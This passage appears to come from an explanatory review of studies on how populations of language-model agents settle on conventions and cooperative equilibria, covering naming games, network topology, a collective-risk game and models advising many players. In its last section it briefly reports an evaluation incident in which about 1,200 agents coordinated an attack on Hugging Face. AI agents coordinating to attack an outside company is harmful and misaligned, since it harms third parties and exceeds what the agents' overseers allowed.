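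The same calculation gives very different results for our running stag hunt example, where the Stag threshold is 2/3. A stag hunter with a memory of five partners switches to Hare if at least two of them hunted hares. A hare hunter switches to Stag only if at least four of them hunted stag. The critical mass is then about 3% for committed hare hunters in a stag-hunting population, and about 40% for committed stag hunters in a hare-hunting one. Moving the population to the better equilibrium therefore takes about 14 times as many committed agents as moving it to the worse one. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction with language models.

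Bias alone can create an asymmetry of this size. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the critical mass for every pair among eight equally good conventions. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some changes that were impossible directly became possible through a third convention. How well a convention resists one alternative is therefore a poor guide to its overall stability.

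### Who meets whom, and what they remember

In all these populations, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) reused the policies extracted from the four models and placed between 1,000 and 100,000 simulated agents on networks. They compared a fully connected network with one in which each agent had four fixed neighbours. The number of neighbours varied in two other networks, one of which had hubs (agents with many more neighbours than most).

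The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents and the same models and payoffs, every run ended at "she" when everyone could meet everyone and at "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

Agreement usually took longer on sparse networks, up to 12 times longer for QwQ agents with four neighbours. But Llama populations never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, and always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the program reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, they again failed to agree.

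Passaro and colleagues then measured the critical mass in populations of 10,000, with committed agents in random positions. The table shows the median over word pairs, leaving out conventions that collapsed without any committed agents. The "preferred" word is the one that usually wins when any two agents can meet.

| Model | To replace the preferred word: everyone meets | Four neighbours | To replace the other word: everyone meets | Four neighbours |
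|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Conventions among GPT-4o and Phi-4 agents were easier to replace when each agent had few neighbours, so tests in which every agent meets every other would overstate their stability. Conventions that used Llama's preferred words were harder to replace when agents had few neighbours.

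The position of the committed agents mattered even more. In the network with hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had few neighbours. An operator who wants to protect a good convention should therefore watch the best-connected agents most closely.

Memory can change how a network affects agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 naming games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, where each copy had three neighbours. They compared eight networks and memory lengths of two, five and ten meetings. Four of the networks were decentralized, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralized, had longer paths and often tight local clusters.

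When agents had a memory of ten meetings, populations on centralized networks settled after about 190 rounds (single meetings), compared with 615 on decentralized ones. With a memory of two, centralized networks were slower, taking 926 rounds compared with 419. Populations that settled quickly did not necessarily agree on one letter, because different clusters could lock in different letters. More letters survived on centralized networks, and a longer memory increased the number of surviving letters on both kinds of network.

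Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that fictitious play, in which an agent chooses the best reply to its partner's past choices, fitted the agents' choices better than a rule that repeats whatever earned the most. In a stag hunt, agents using fictitious play would stay at all-Hare like other best-repliers, and a longer memory would make them slower to respond when others began switching to Stag.

### Copies that share the cost of avoiding a disaster

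In the collective-risk game, unlike the naming game, some equilibria have higher payoffs than others. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

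If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units. This is an equilibrium when p is at least one half. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing, unless the catastrophe is certain.

When the risk is high, the choice between these two plans is a stag hunt for six players. With p = 0.9, each player keeps 20 if everyone pays the fair share and 4 on average if nobody does. A player who pays keeps only 2 on average if anyone else doesn't. If these were the only two plans, paying would be better only if each of the other five paid with probability above about 0.64.

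Huynh and colleagues ran 110 games, spread evenly over 11 risk levels from 0 to 1, with six copies of each of five models. The best possible average payoff over these levels was 25.5.

| Model | Games that reached the target | Average paid per player at zero risk | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 37.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 20.9 | 18.9 |
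| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 18.0 | 10.9 |

A high success rate does not show that a model compared the two equilibria. At zero risk, paying only loses money, but four of the five models still paid. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost exactly the fair share at every risk level, which gave the best outcome when the risk was above one half but wasted money when it was below. Grok 4.20 always reached the target but kept paying long after the savings were safe.

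Qwen3-235B's groups failed for a different reason. Nearly every copy contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the pool fell just short. Every group would have succeeded if each copy had repeated its previous move. The copies all stopped at the same time because they shared a habit.

The prompt could change some of these defaults. When told that only their own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk. But they still paid about 20 units at 10% risk, where paying nothing would have earned much more on average. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. A very risk-averse player, however, might also pay at low risk.

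### Selection within one group and across many

Operators may replace models that earn little with models that earn more. Whether this favours cooperation depends on which agents they compare. Huynh and colleagues also ran games that mixed two models, and used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread. In their calculation, an agent compares its average payoff with another agent's and is more likely to copy that agent's model if that agent earned more.

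If the population is a single table of six, the model that pays least has the advantage, because everyone at the table faces the same catastrophe. Suppose one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents at p = 0.9 and skips the last payment. As a result, the pool reaches only 118 and misses the target, but the Qwen agent keeps 2.2 on average while each Gemini agent keeps 2.

If the same Qwen agent joins 29 Gemini agents and all 30 are seated at random at tables of six, most of the Gemini agents are at other tables and still earn 20. The Gemini agents average about 16.9, while the Qwen agent still earns 2.2. Imitation therefore favours Gemini, just as random pairing let successful stag hunters spread in the population models.

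The calculation with the measured payoffs gave the same pattern. With one table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At p = 0.9, groups of the favoured models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the operator picked a model at random. With 30 agents, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen3-235B already occurred at seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B at both population sizes.

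These results depend on which models are available and on how strongly agents respond to payoff differences, and no agents copied each other. Even so, a fairly robust practical lesson is that an operator who ranks agents only against others in their own group can reward the agent that made the group fail.

### When a few models advise many players

The agents described so far each try to earn points for themselves. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large population advised by a few models, each of which maximizes the total payoff of its own clients. Clients meet at random, without knowing which model advises their opponent. They follow the advice they are given, so the models become the strategic players.

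This changes the equilibria only if a model can advise more than one player in the same game. Suppose one model advises 90% of players in a prisoner's dilemma and another advises the remaining 10%. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the defector loses nothing.

The large model's advice to its clients is to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other. The small model's clients mostly meet cooperators, so its advice is to defect. Clients of the large model lose 2.3 on average, while clients of the small one lose only 0.4. In a majority game, where players share a prize if they choose the more popular action, the large model's clients do better than the small model's.

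The same reasoning applies to the stag hunt. Suppose a model advises a share s of players in the running example and everyone else hunts hares. If it recommends Stag, its clients earn 2 when they meet each other and −1 otherwise, or 3s − 1 on average. If it recommends Hare, they earn 1. Stag is therefore the better advice if s exceeds 2/3, which is also the Stag threshold, and everyone hunting hares is then not an equilibrium. Once this model recommends Stag, more than 2/3 of players hunt stag, so every other model should recommend it too.

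If two models each advise half of the players, neither can move the population out of the Hare equilibrium alone, because recommending Stag would earn its clients only 0.5, compared with 1 from Hare. A single model that advises everyone would recommend Stag, because its clients would then earn 2 instead of 1, as under the shared-policy objective. Market share matters here only because the model considers the gains of all its clients together. A model that answers each client separately, treating the other clients' choices as fixed, would still recommend Hare.

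If the game repeats, many more outcomes become possible. Shaki and colleagues prove that models can sustain, at least approximately, any feasible outcome that gives each model a higher payoff than the others could force it down to. These outcomes include cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also inefficient ones, so the result doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future and make no claim about current systems, which mostly aim to give each user a useful answer.

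### Agents outside controlled experiments

There is much less evidence about deployed agents. Passaro and colleagues point to Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where hundreds of thousands of agents have formed strongly hierarchical communities. They also cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident occurred during an evaluation rather than in ordinary deployment.

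Both cases show that large numbers of agents can organize themselves outside a naming game. We don't know the payoffs of the alternatives in either case, so we cannot tell whether the agents reached a better equilibrium or a safer one. No published study seems to measure this choice among deployed agents. Such a study would need to record who meets whom, what each agent remembers and how much payoff agents lose when they mismatch, since the laboratory results suggest that all three can affect the outcome.
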